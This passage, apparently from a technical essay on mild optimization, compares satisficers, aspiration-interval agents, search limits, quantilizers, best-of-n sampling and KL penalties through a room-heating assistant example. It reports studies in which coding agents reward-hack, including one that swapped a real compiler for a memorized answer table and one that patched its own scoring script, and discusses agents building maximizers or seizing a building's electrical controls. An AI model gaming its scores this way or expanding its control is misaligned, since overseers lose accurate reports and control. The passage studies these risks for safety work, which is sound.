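Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers agents that settle for an adequate option, but its result is a count over every relabeling of a goal. It doesn't establish whether an assistant that settles for an adequate plan for a building manager's particular goal will leave the power supply alone. That depends on the rule the assistant uses to choose a plan, and writers on AI use the word "satisficing" for several different rules.

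### Simon's rule for when to stop

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, proposed satisficing as a more realistic account of human choice than maximization. A person who satisfices examines options one at a time, takes the first that reaches their aspiration level (the result they would regard as good enough), and stops looking. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) started from the limits of the person who chooses, and a 1956 sequel dealt with the environment.

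The agent in section 2's toy model also stops early, but it decides when to stop by weighing the benefit of the next unit of effort against its drawbacks. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, reports the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that, under that kind of rule, forecasting what more searching will bring can take more knowledge and computation than choosing the best option in the first place. Simon's rule doesn't need this forecast because it only compares an option with one number.

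Simon also wrote that when good enough options are hard to find, a person can lower their aspiration level or widen the set of options they consider. He expected more persistent people to rely more on widening. In a power cut, two assistants can both satisfice in Simon's sense but act differently. One that lowers its aspiration level accepts a room at 17 degrees and reports the problem, while one that widens its search starts looking at the electrical controls.

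An agent that can't lower its aspiration level may never settle at all. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze an agent that repeatedly picks the option with the highest value under this formula:

value = (option's share of past trials) × (its average result − aspiration level)

Suppose one heating plan has worked on 80 percent of days and another on 70 percent. With an aspiration level of 75 percent, only the first plan has a positive value, so the agent keeps using it. With a level of 90 percent, both values are negative, and a plan's shortfall counts for less the more rarely the agent has used it. The agent therefore keeps switching, and in the long run it uses the worse plan about one day in three. A plan it has never tried has a value of 0, which is higher than both, so the agent will try a generator next if one is on the list.

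In simulations of simple repeated choices, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting the agent's aspiration level in response to evidence reduced its losses. In Wall's simulations of organizations with satisficing managers, however, closer links between the managers' decisions made their aspiration levels oscillate and led to intense searching. A good-enough target prevents such searching only if the agent can reach it by ordinary means.

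### A threshold allows extreme plans

Suppose the manager wants the room at 20 degrees until six this evening, and the assistant's utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The assistant thinks of four plans, in this order:

| Plan | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Run the radiator on a timer | 0.90 |
| Check the thermometer every hour and adjust the radiator | 0.96 |
| Add a portable heater | 0.98 |
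| Install a generator and take over the electrical controls | 0.99999999 |

Under Simon's rule with an aspiration level of 0.95, the assistant picks the hourly checks and never evaluates the portable heater or the generator. A maximizer with capped utility still picks the generator, just as the broomstick in section 2 kept pouring. AI researchers usually use "satisficer" to mean an agent with a threshold on expected utility. With a threshold of 0.95, such an agent may pick any plan except the timer, so the threshold allows a mild plan but doesn't require one. Arbital makes the same point with the example of painting a car pink, noting that a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 also meets a threshold of 0.95.

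A satisficer's behavior therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, and the threshold doesn't determine that. A designer could add a rule to choose either the plan that uses the fewest resources or the first one found. But Arbital notes that at many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranking option is just as easy as taking a random good one. Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable plan avoids this because the search order determines the choice, but its safety then depends on that order. If the assistant happened to think of the generator first, it would choose that plan.

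Capping an agent's utility can also lead to different choices about gambles than giving it a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent that wants paperclips and has a target of 9. A reader pointed out that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes the threshold. If the agent's utility instead stops rising at 9 paperclips, the same gamble is worth almost nothing, and the agent would rather make 9 for certain. A cap and a threshold therefore can't replace each other, because the cap protects against absurd gambles while the threshold lets the agent stop early.

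### When a satisficer would build a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer can meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same utility function and abilities will do at least as well as the satisficer, unless other agents penalize it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer has a complicated strategy that meets the threshold, it can also meet it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. This is the easier plan when rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out the strategy.

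A reader objected that a satisficer would stay as it is if its expected utility were already high enough. Armstrong answered that a satisficer that always did this would never get anything done. It has to take some action that meets its threshold, and becoming a maximizer is one such action.

Another reader described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its threshold. Sally, whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss her expected result is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected result to exactly 9.

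The example shows that the problem is real, but Sally can solve it without becoming a maximizer. She could bind herself to refuse the first prize and otherwise remain a satisficer. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss instead of deciding move by move, she wouldn't have to change at all.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of deciding, but it also approves of others, including maximization. Forbidding it to edit its own code doesn't solve this, because it can build a maximizer or get one to do the work. Arbital compares this to a clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI because that takes only a limited amount of effort. The helper may also keep going after the satisficer's standard has been met. For example, the room assistant's helper could still be buying generators when the assistant reports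 at six that the room is warm.

Whether delegation is the easy option depends on the task. Suppose setting up a maximizer takes 200 steps. Scheduling one radiator until six takes three steps, so an assistant that prefers less work has no reason to delegate. Planning a year's maintenance for 500 buildings might take 5,000 steps, so delegating would save work. A wide goal can thus make a satisficer more dangerous by making the ordinary plan take more steps than setting up a maximizer. A strict threshold can also make a satisficer more dangerous, even on a small task, if no ordinary plan meets it. If the assistant can start another AI agent with a single command, delegation may be the easy option even for one radiator.

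The satisficer must also think the maximizer is likely to succeed. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse opposition, and might instead make modest demands that people would probably meet. But the satisficer has this reason for restraint only as long as it expects the opposition to succeed.

### Targets with an upper end

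An agent told to reach a threshold can still maximize, because a threshold sets no upper limit. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that aims for a bounded range instead. The agent tracks one or more quantities that any action can change, such as heat delivered and money spent. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable combinations of expected final totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

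With a single quantity, the aspiration set is an interval, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Starting from the end of the task and working backwards, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it can still reach from each situation and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method it likes. It gives that action a target of its own by sliding the current interval until it fits within what the action can reach, and shrinking it if it is too wide.
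3. If the action's target lies too low or too high, the agent also picks an action that errs in the other direction. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the average inside the current interval.
4. After acting, the agent sees which situation it is in and gives that situation a new target. It sets these targets so that their average over everything that could have happened, including what each outcome has already added to the total, stays within the action's target. Then it returns to step 2.

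Suppose the manager wants the room to receive an expected total of 9 to 11 units of heat. The agent can still reach totals between 0 and 6 if it airs the room, and between 12 and 20 if it runs the radiator at full power. It therefore shifts its target interval down to 4–6 for airing and up to 12–14 for heating. If it airs the room with probability 3/8 and heats it with probability 5/8, the expected total stays between 9 and 11. Shrinking the shifted targets gives the agent more freedom in choosing these probabilities. With the single points 6 and 12 as targets, for example, it can air the room half the time.

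In this example, the room's expected total is right, but whichever action the agent draws, the room ends up too cold or too hot. To address this, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce the variance of the total. The method also works with several quantities, although the interval becomes a shape with many sides and the arithmetic gets harder.

Unlike a maximizer, which has to take the best action, this agent can usually fulfill its aspiration in many ways, so in step 2 it can use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion is how closely an action matches a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar work. Another is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given position if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned.

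In a world without chance, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent can bring about. An assistant with one decision left and three radiator settings has a potential of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If access to the building's controls gives it 12 possible combinations, the potential rises to about 3.6 bits. Penalizing disordering potential therefore discourages the assistant from acquiring the controls, even if it would never use them. Dima and colleagues warn against minimizing any safety criterion as far as possible, because that would itself be hard optimization. They recommend making worse actions less likely instead.

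The target interval alone doesn't protect the power supply, because an assistant could seize the electrical controls on some days and let the room go cold on others, and the average could still fall within the interval. The interval removes the pressure to maximize, but the safety criteria have to protect the power supply. If the user only asks for "at least" a certain total, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But as its target intervals shift and narrow, their upper ends can fall below the highest total it can still reach, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

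The guarantee requires a complete model of a finite world where the probabilities are known and no situation occurs twice. Nobody has such a model of a building with tenants. Dima and colleagues think an agent could learn the necessary estimates instead, and they report encouraging early results for one quantity.

### Limits on search

Bounded search restricts how an agent looks for plans rather than which plans it accepts. It might limit how many options the agent considers, how much computation it uses, how long its plans are or how many steps it may take. Such a limit can keep the assistant from finding the electrical controls, much as poor exploration kept DQN in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

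How well this works depends on how rare the expansive plans are. If the assistant draws N plans at random from an ordinary range, and a share p of the plans in that range involve the electrical controls, the probability that it draws at least one such plan is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Share of plans that use the controls | 10 plans considered | 1,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
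| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With a cap of 1,000 plans, the search almost never finds the controls in the first row and almost always finds them in the last. Wahi (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Limiting the number of answers restricts how far the system's behavior can drift from its starting point, but a harmful option close to that point remains easy to find.

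Wahi describes a working system in which another AI model judged its explanations. A revision to the system's instructions raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent because the system had adopted vocabulary the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A cap on the number or length of such revisions might not have helped, since a one-line instruction can change behavior greatly.

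Limiting the length of plans greatly reduces how many an AI can consider. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and a trillion plans of twelve. If taking over the electrical controls requires twelve steps, a five-step planner can't consider the whole plan. But the length of a plan depends on what counts as a step. "Ask an electrician to connect the controls to my account" is one step for the assistant, even if the electrician needs many steps to do it.

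A limit on each search may also fail to limit the whole task. An assistant that plans five steps, carries them out and then plans again can reach the controls in three rounds if each round looks useful by itself. It might ask for a password to diagnose a fault and later discover what else the password gives access to. The searches also add up, since 100 plans per decision become 100,000 plans over 1,000 decisions. A limit on the total would be safer, but the assistant could have used it up by the time the radiator breaks.

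An assistant can get around all of these limits by delegating. Even with very little computation of its own, it can rent more or hand the problem to a system without a cap. Arbital proposes that optimization done by anything an agent creates should count toward the agent's own limit. Under that rule the assistant could still start a helper, provided the helper was equally mild. Applying the rule requires a way to measure the helper's optimization, and the available measures can give very different results for the same system (section 1).

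### What happens when coding agents search longer

Studies of coding agents provide some evidence about longer searches because researchers can record every step. These studies measure reward hacking, in which an agent raises its proxy score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They show whether more optimization makes agents more likely to choose plans their designers would reject, although reward hacking is different from control expansion.

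*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes as an appendix an earlier paper by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. In the earlier paper's main experiment, agents running on three leading models spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors, on 43 tasks from a benchmark called KernelBench. The agents saw only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the program into a full training run of a neural network and checked whether the training got faster.

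After 10 steps, the share of tasks with an isolated speedup was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The paper's abstract calls these figures rates of reward hacking, but they equal those rates only if every real speedup also shows up in isolation. The researchers suggest that the early steps capture most of the real gains and that later steps increasingly exploit the proxy. If so, a limit of 10 or 20 steps would have prevented much of the hacking and kept most of the real gains.

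The paper also covers ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest tasks. On these, 46.8 percent of the optimizations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one, compared with 73.8 percent on KernelBench. The paper compares step 10 with step 100 only on KernelBench. Asking the agents to review their own work for hacking was not a dependable substitute for a limit. When they reviewed their work after each improvement, the rate fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on KernelBench but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench.

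*SpecBench* itself uses larger tasks. Agents write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, and can check their work against visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then check those features in combination. Zhao and colleagues found that further search didn't reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

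In one run, an agent was given the task of writing a C compiler. It first wrote a real one, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of memorized answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score. Simon's rule with an aspiration level of 50 percent would have stopped at the real compiler, but with a level of 95 percent it would have rejected the compiler and accepted the table. A satisficer's safety therefore depends on its threshold, and in this run the right threshold is obvious only in hindsight.

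The gap in the worst tenth of runs also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents often built features that worked separately but not together, and weaker models did this more than stronger ones. Most failures were not deliberate tricks. Limiting an agent's ability is therefore a poor way to make it optimize mildly, since a weak agent can chase a score as persistently as a strong one while understanding the task less well.

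A later experiment by some of the same researchers complicates the case for step limits. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite the code of its own research agent for eight days, keeping the versions that scored best on hidden data. Every version used the same model and had the same budget for each task. On a small sample of 38 combinations of a program and a training run, none of which had been used to choose the versions, the original agent hacked in 21 cases (55 percent) and the final version in 12 (32 percent).

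The final version is a better optimizer by most standards. It pursues several approaches at once instead of always refining the top scorer, and its shorter prompts cost less, which can allow more search steps on a fixed budget. It also reminds the model in every prompt that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't determine which changes reduced the hacking. If the reminder did, the improvement came from describing the goal better, not from changing how the agent searched.

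The final version also contains a patch that the system wrote for one task's hidden scoring script, which had crashed on every test whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, since the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. It is also a small case of control expansion, because the system changed how its own work was scored.

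## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better options

A satisficer still needs a way to choose among the plans that pass its threshold. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one with the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions among those people would ordinarily take. She posted about the idea in 2015 and presented a paper on it in 2016. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

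### How a quantilizer picks a plan

The designer chooses a utility function, a base distribution and a fraction q. The base distribution gives every plan a probability, for example the probability that a human caretaker would use it. The quantilizer then follows five steps:

1. Estimate the expected utility of each plan.
2. Sort the plans from best to worst.
3. Go down the list and add up the plans' base probabilities until the total reaches q.
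4. Discard every plan below that point.
5. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore draws from the best tenth of what caretakers do, measured by probability rather than by the number of plans. Even a million bizarre plans take up almost none of that tenth if caretakers hardly ever use them.

The table applies the rule to the four heating plans from section 6. The q = 1 column shows the base probabilities, which are invented.

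| Plan | Chance of success | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the radiator on a timer | 0.90 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check the thermometer every hour | 0.96 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Add a portable heater | 0.98 | 9.99% | 19.98% | 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Install a generator and take over the electrical controls | 0.99999999 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

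At q = 1 the assistant imitates caretakers. At q = 0.1 it almost always adds a portable heater, which works better than 90 percent of the actions caretakers take. At q = 0.0001 it always takes over the controls, as a maximizer would.

### Why the risk grows at most 1/q-fold

The probabilities in step 5 have to sum to 1, so the quantilizer divides each remaining plan's base probability by q. Only the last plan on the list can get less than this. At q = 0.5, for example, the timer fills the last 10 percentage points of the top half, so its probability is 20 percent. If D(a) is the base probability of plan a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then for every plan:

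Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each plan has a cost c(a) that the utility function leaves out, and no cost is below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (expected cost of ordinary conduct)/q

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore cause at most 10 times as much harm on average as ordinary behavior, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

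To apply this to control expansion, let a plan's cost be 1 if it extends the agent's control beyond its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability of control expansion. The designer only needs good reason to think that people rarely use expansive plans, and doesn't have to list them or even be able to recognize one. The bound also holds if the utility function is wrong, because it doesn't depend on how the quantilizer ranks the plans.

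MIRI suggests that quantilizers may also avoid the satisficer's incentive to build a maximizer. If caretakers almost never hand their work to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even if that would raise its expected utility. This protection depends on what people ordinarily do. If one caretaker in ten delegates the heating to a powerful AI agent, and this works better than anything else caretakers do, a 0.1-quantilizer will delegate every time.

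### Why no other rule has a better worst case

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, presents a version of the theorem with three assumptions:

- The agent's true performance is its stated utility plus a hidden part that the designer left out.
- The hidden part can't be higher than some ceiling. In the simplest version the ceiling is 0, so hidden effects can only be harmful.
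- The average hidden harm of ordinary conduct is at most k.

If these hold, no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than the best quantilizer. The worst case is an adversary who knows the agent's strategy and can attach hidden harm to any plan, as long as the average harm under the base distribution stays at k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the harm on the plan whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. A plan that caretakers use once in 10,000 times can carry a harm of 10,000k. A maximizer that always picks this plan causes all of that harm. A 0.1-quantilizer picks it at most once in 1,000 times, so it causes at most 10k on average.

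The worst case an adversary can create depends only on the largest factor by which the agent raises any plan's probability. An agent that has already made one plan ten times as likely can therefore do the same for other plans without making its worst case worse. It should make the highest-ranking plans ten times as likely until the probabilities sum to 1 and drop the rest, which makes it a 0.1-quantilizer.

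When the ceiling is 0, the guarantee is:

true performance ≥ expected utility − k/q

Lowering q raises the first term but also increases the possible harm. For the four heating plans, the guaranteed performance is as follows.

| Average hidden harm k | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.880 |
| 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.880 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.480 | −4.02 |

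Of these four settings, 0.1 is best when caretakers do very little hidden harm, and 0.5 is best when they do more. In the last row, the assistant should just imitate the caretakers.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a designer who knows which plans are harmful can do better. If the dangerous plans are all in the top 0.01 percent of the ranking, the designer could exclude that portion and keep the portable heater. A quantilizer doesn't do this, because the theorem assumes no knowledge of which plans are harmful.

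### A small task can require a very small q

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million extends the assistant's control beyond its goal. A 0.01-quantilizer then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan each time it chooses. Over 1,000 independent choices, its chance of picking at least one is at most about 10 percent.

If fewer than one ordinary plan in 100 does the task, some of the plans in the top 1 percent fail, so the designer has to lower q further.

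| Ordinary plans that do the task | Largest q at which every choice works | Highest risk per choice | Highest risk over 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The third row corresponds to the building with a failing boiler in section 1, which required 13.3 bits of optimization. The goal still covers one room, but the guarantee is a hundred times weaker than for a task that one plan in 100 accomplishes. A city's heating planner might need only 1 bit if half of all competent officers' plans would work. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on how rare success is among ordinary plans, and success can be very rare even when the goal is narrow.

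These figures are upper limits, and the actual risk can be much lower. If the expansive plans rank badly, the quantilizer discards them and the risk is zero. But plans that secure the power supply are likely to rank near the top during a power cut, and then the risk can reach the limit. In the table of heating plans, the risk of choosing the generator equals the limit at every value of q.

### Ordinary plans that do nothing useful

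A base distribution can look safe because most of its plans accomplish nothing. But people would probably rerun the agent until it produced a plan that does something interesting, which is why Turner's warning in section 5 is about those plans.

Suppose one plan in a million is expansive, one in 1,000 is useful, and every expansive plan is useful. Then one useful plan in 1,000 is expansive. A 0.01-quantilizer draws a useless plan nine times out of ten, so its manager has to run it about ten times to get a useful one. Each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing an expansive plan, but the plan the manager finally accepts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being expansive.

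Deciding whose conduct counts as ordinary can also be difficult. A very accurate model of one caretaker might predict a single plan with near certainty. The top 1 percent of the predicted distribution would be that same plan, so quantilizing would change nothing. A distribution over many caretakers' plans offers more options, but it also includes the plans of careless caretakers.

MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For instance, if nearly every ordinary plan fails, a 0.1-quantilizer will mostly choose plans that fail.

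### When small choices add up

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, because a limit on each choice doesn't limit a combination of choices to the same degree. Suppose taking over the electrical controls requires six steps in a row, and a caretaker would take each step with a probability of 10 percent. The caretaker would then take all six once in a million times. But if each step ranks in the top tenth of the options available at that moment, an assistant that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at every step will always take all six.

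The designer could instead have the assistant quantilize once, over complete plans for the day. A 0.1-quantilizer would then take over the controls at most once in 100,000 days, but it would be much less useful. If a good day requires six decisions that each fall in the top tenth, only one ordinary day in a million is good, and the quantilizer would rarely choose a plan for one. Lowering q to one in a million would restore the assistant's performance but remove the guarantee.

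Another option is to limit how often the agent gets into each situation, relative to how often ordinary conduct leads there. If caretakers hold the electrical controls for a millionth of the time, a tenfold limit lets the assistant hold them for at most a hundred-thousandth of the time. For a finite model of the building, a computer can calculate a good policy of this kind in time polynomial in the model's size. This approach works if the harm depends on which situations the agent gets into, and it requires a model that distinguishes them, including those in which the assistant holds the controls.

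If the harms of separate choices simply add up, and no choice affects later ones, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of ordinary conduct.

### Hidden benefits

The bound on harm assumes that the hidden effects of a plan can only be harmful, but ordinary behavior can also have benefits that nobody wrote into the goal. A caretaker who walks around to check thermometers may notice a gas leak. If the assistant quantilizes for a warm room, it may drop the walks. Carey extended Taylor's analysis to cover such cases.

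| Hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited benefits, unlimited harm | A quantilizer |
| Unlimited benefits, limited harm | Either a maximizer or pure imitation |
| Unlimited in both directions | Pure imitation |

In the second row, a maximizer loses at most the largest possible harm, and an imitator loses at most k on average. Which has the better guarantee depends on these two limits and on how much stated utility the maximizer gains.

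Quantilizers fail in the third row because large benefits and harms can cancel out in ordinary conduct. Suppose caretakers use two plans equally often, one with a hidden benefit of a million and one with a hidden harm of a million. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful plan heats the room slightly better, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks it and does a million in harm each time.

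Even in the first row, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q if hidden benefits can be as large as c. For a 0.01-quantilizer, this reduction is 99c.

Goal scope therefore affects how well quantilizing works. The hidden benefits of heating one room for a day are probably small, so the first row is a reasonable description. An agent that runs a large company for years may affect the world in so many ways that nobody can limit either the benefits or the harm. In that case, only imitation has a guarantee.

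### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that differed from the true score. He collected recordings of people playing, ranked them by the proxy and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q. He compared these networks with an imitator, which learned from all the recordings, and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

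| Environment | Recordings | Proxy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Penalty for every step taken |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance traveled |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

The maximizers earned high proxy scores and low true scores in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. The robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

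The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three environments but clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the maximizers were the only baseline that the quantilizers beat in all three.

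The results also don't follow the theory closely. Of the three, only Video Pinball gives a quantilizer a guarantee, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so selecting recordings by the proxy also selected better players.

Part of the mismatch may come from how Carey built the quantilizers. The theory assumes access to the whole base distribution, but the networks learned from a limited number of recordings and only approximated the quantilizer's choices. In Hopper, the top 1 percent is about 38 recordings, but in Video Pinball it would be only about four. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about control expansion, because none of the environments contains anything outside the task for an agent to take over.

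### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But AI developers often use a closely related method, best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model predicts how good people would find each answer, so its score is a proxy.

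In best-of-n sampling, the base distribution is the language model's usual answers. Let u be the share of those answers that score lower than a particular answer. If one of the n draws is that answer, the system returns it only when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be that answer, so best-of-n sampling makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, assuming no ties. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to reproduce the results of best-of-n sampling, estimates u by drawing several answers and counting how many score no higher than the one in question.

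This factor is at most n, so best-of-n sampling has the same limit on expected cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Under that limit, the quantilizer scores slightly higher on average, as Taylor's theorem implies. The answer from a 0.01-quantilizer scores higher than 99.5 percent of ordinary answers on average, while the best of 100 scores higher than 99.0 percent.

A common measure of how far a system has moved from its base distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which the system has changed an answer's probability, taken over the answers the system actually gives. For best-of-n sampling, this is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the winning answers is −1/n, so:

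KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

If different answers can have the same score, this is an upper bound.

| Samples n | Share of ordinary answers beaten on average | Largest increase in any answer's probability | KL divergence (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1-fold | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 10-fold | 1.40 |
| 100 | 99% | 100-fold | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 10,000-fold | 8.21 |

A hard task that needs 10,000 sampled answers takes 10,000 times as much computation as generating one. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), doubted that the benefit justifies this. He argued that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. This follows from the bound, because lowering q improves the answers but also increases the possible harm. But a quantilizer can be safer than an agent that maximizes the same score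 without a base distribution.

### KL penalties

Developers can also train a model to stay near its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model and usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

expected score − (1/λ) × KL divergence

The best solution reweights the original model's answers in the same way as the Boltzmann optimizer from section 1, with λ as its optimizing power. When λ is small, the penalty is heavy and the model stays almost unchanged.

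A KL penalty limits risk less strictly than a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose an assistant raises the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to 1 percent and otherwise acts normally. A quantilizer could produce this 10,000-fold increase only if q were 0.0001 or lower. The KL divergence is only 0.08. A 0.5-quantilizer has a larger divergence, 0.69, but can at most double the plan's probability.

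Such a shift can happen if the reward model greatly overrates the plan. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who showed that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats RLHF as this kind of reweighting, and concludes that it improves results when the objective is stable and correct but can amplify the error when the learned reward doesn't match true quality.

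The random draw also helps limit harm. Some algorithms instead always take the action with the highest weighted sum of utility and closeness to human behavior. Carey showed that these algorithms can cause unlimited harm when there is a continuum of actions. Each individual action then has a base probability of zero, so always picking the same one raises its probability by an infinite factor.

### When more samples make the answers worse

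The coding agents in section 6 exploited their proxy more as they searched longer. Best-of-n sampling can have the same problem because of the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer with the highest score may have won because the reward model overrated it, and an overrated answer is more likely to appear when there are more answers to choose from.

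Suppose a reward model gives answers scores that are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top-scoring 5 percent of answers are worthless because they exploit flaws in the reward model, while every other answer is exactly as good as its score.

| Samples n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The score keeps rising with more samples, but true quality peaks at four samples and then falls sharply. A quantilizer has the same weakness in this example. Its true quality peaks at 0.69 when q is about 0.3 and falls to zero when q is 0.05.

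Khalaf and colleagues proved that true quality can change direction at most once as n increases. It can therefore rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The theorem doesn't show that quality always declines eventually, although they call it the inevitability of reward hacking. If quality peaks, the peak is easy to find because there is only one.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers that a small language model gave to a single prompt. They used a second small model's scores as the proxy and set the true scores themselves, so that the two agreed except at the very top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. As expected, true quality rose and then fell as n increased. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on the judgments of a more reliable one, sometimes after deliberately making a quarter of those judgments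 wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and in some runs more samples eventually lowered true quality. The reliable judge was itself a reward model, so this experiment measured disagreement between two models, not human opinion.

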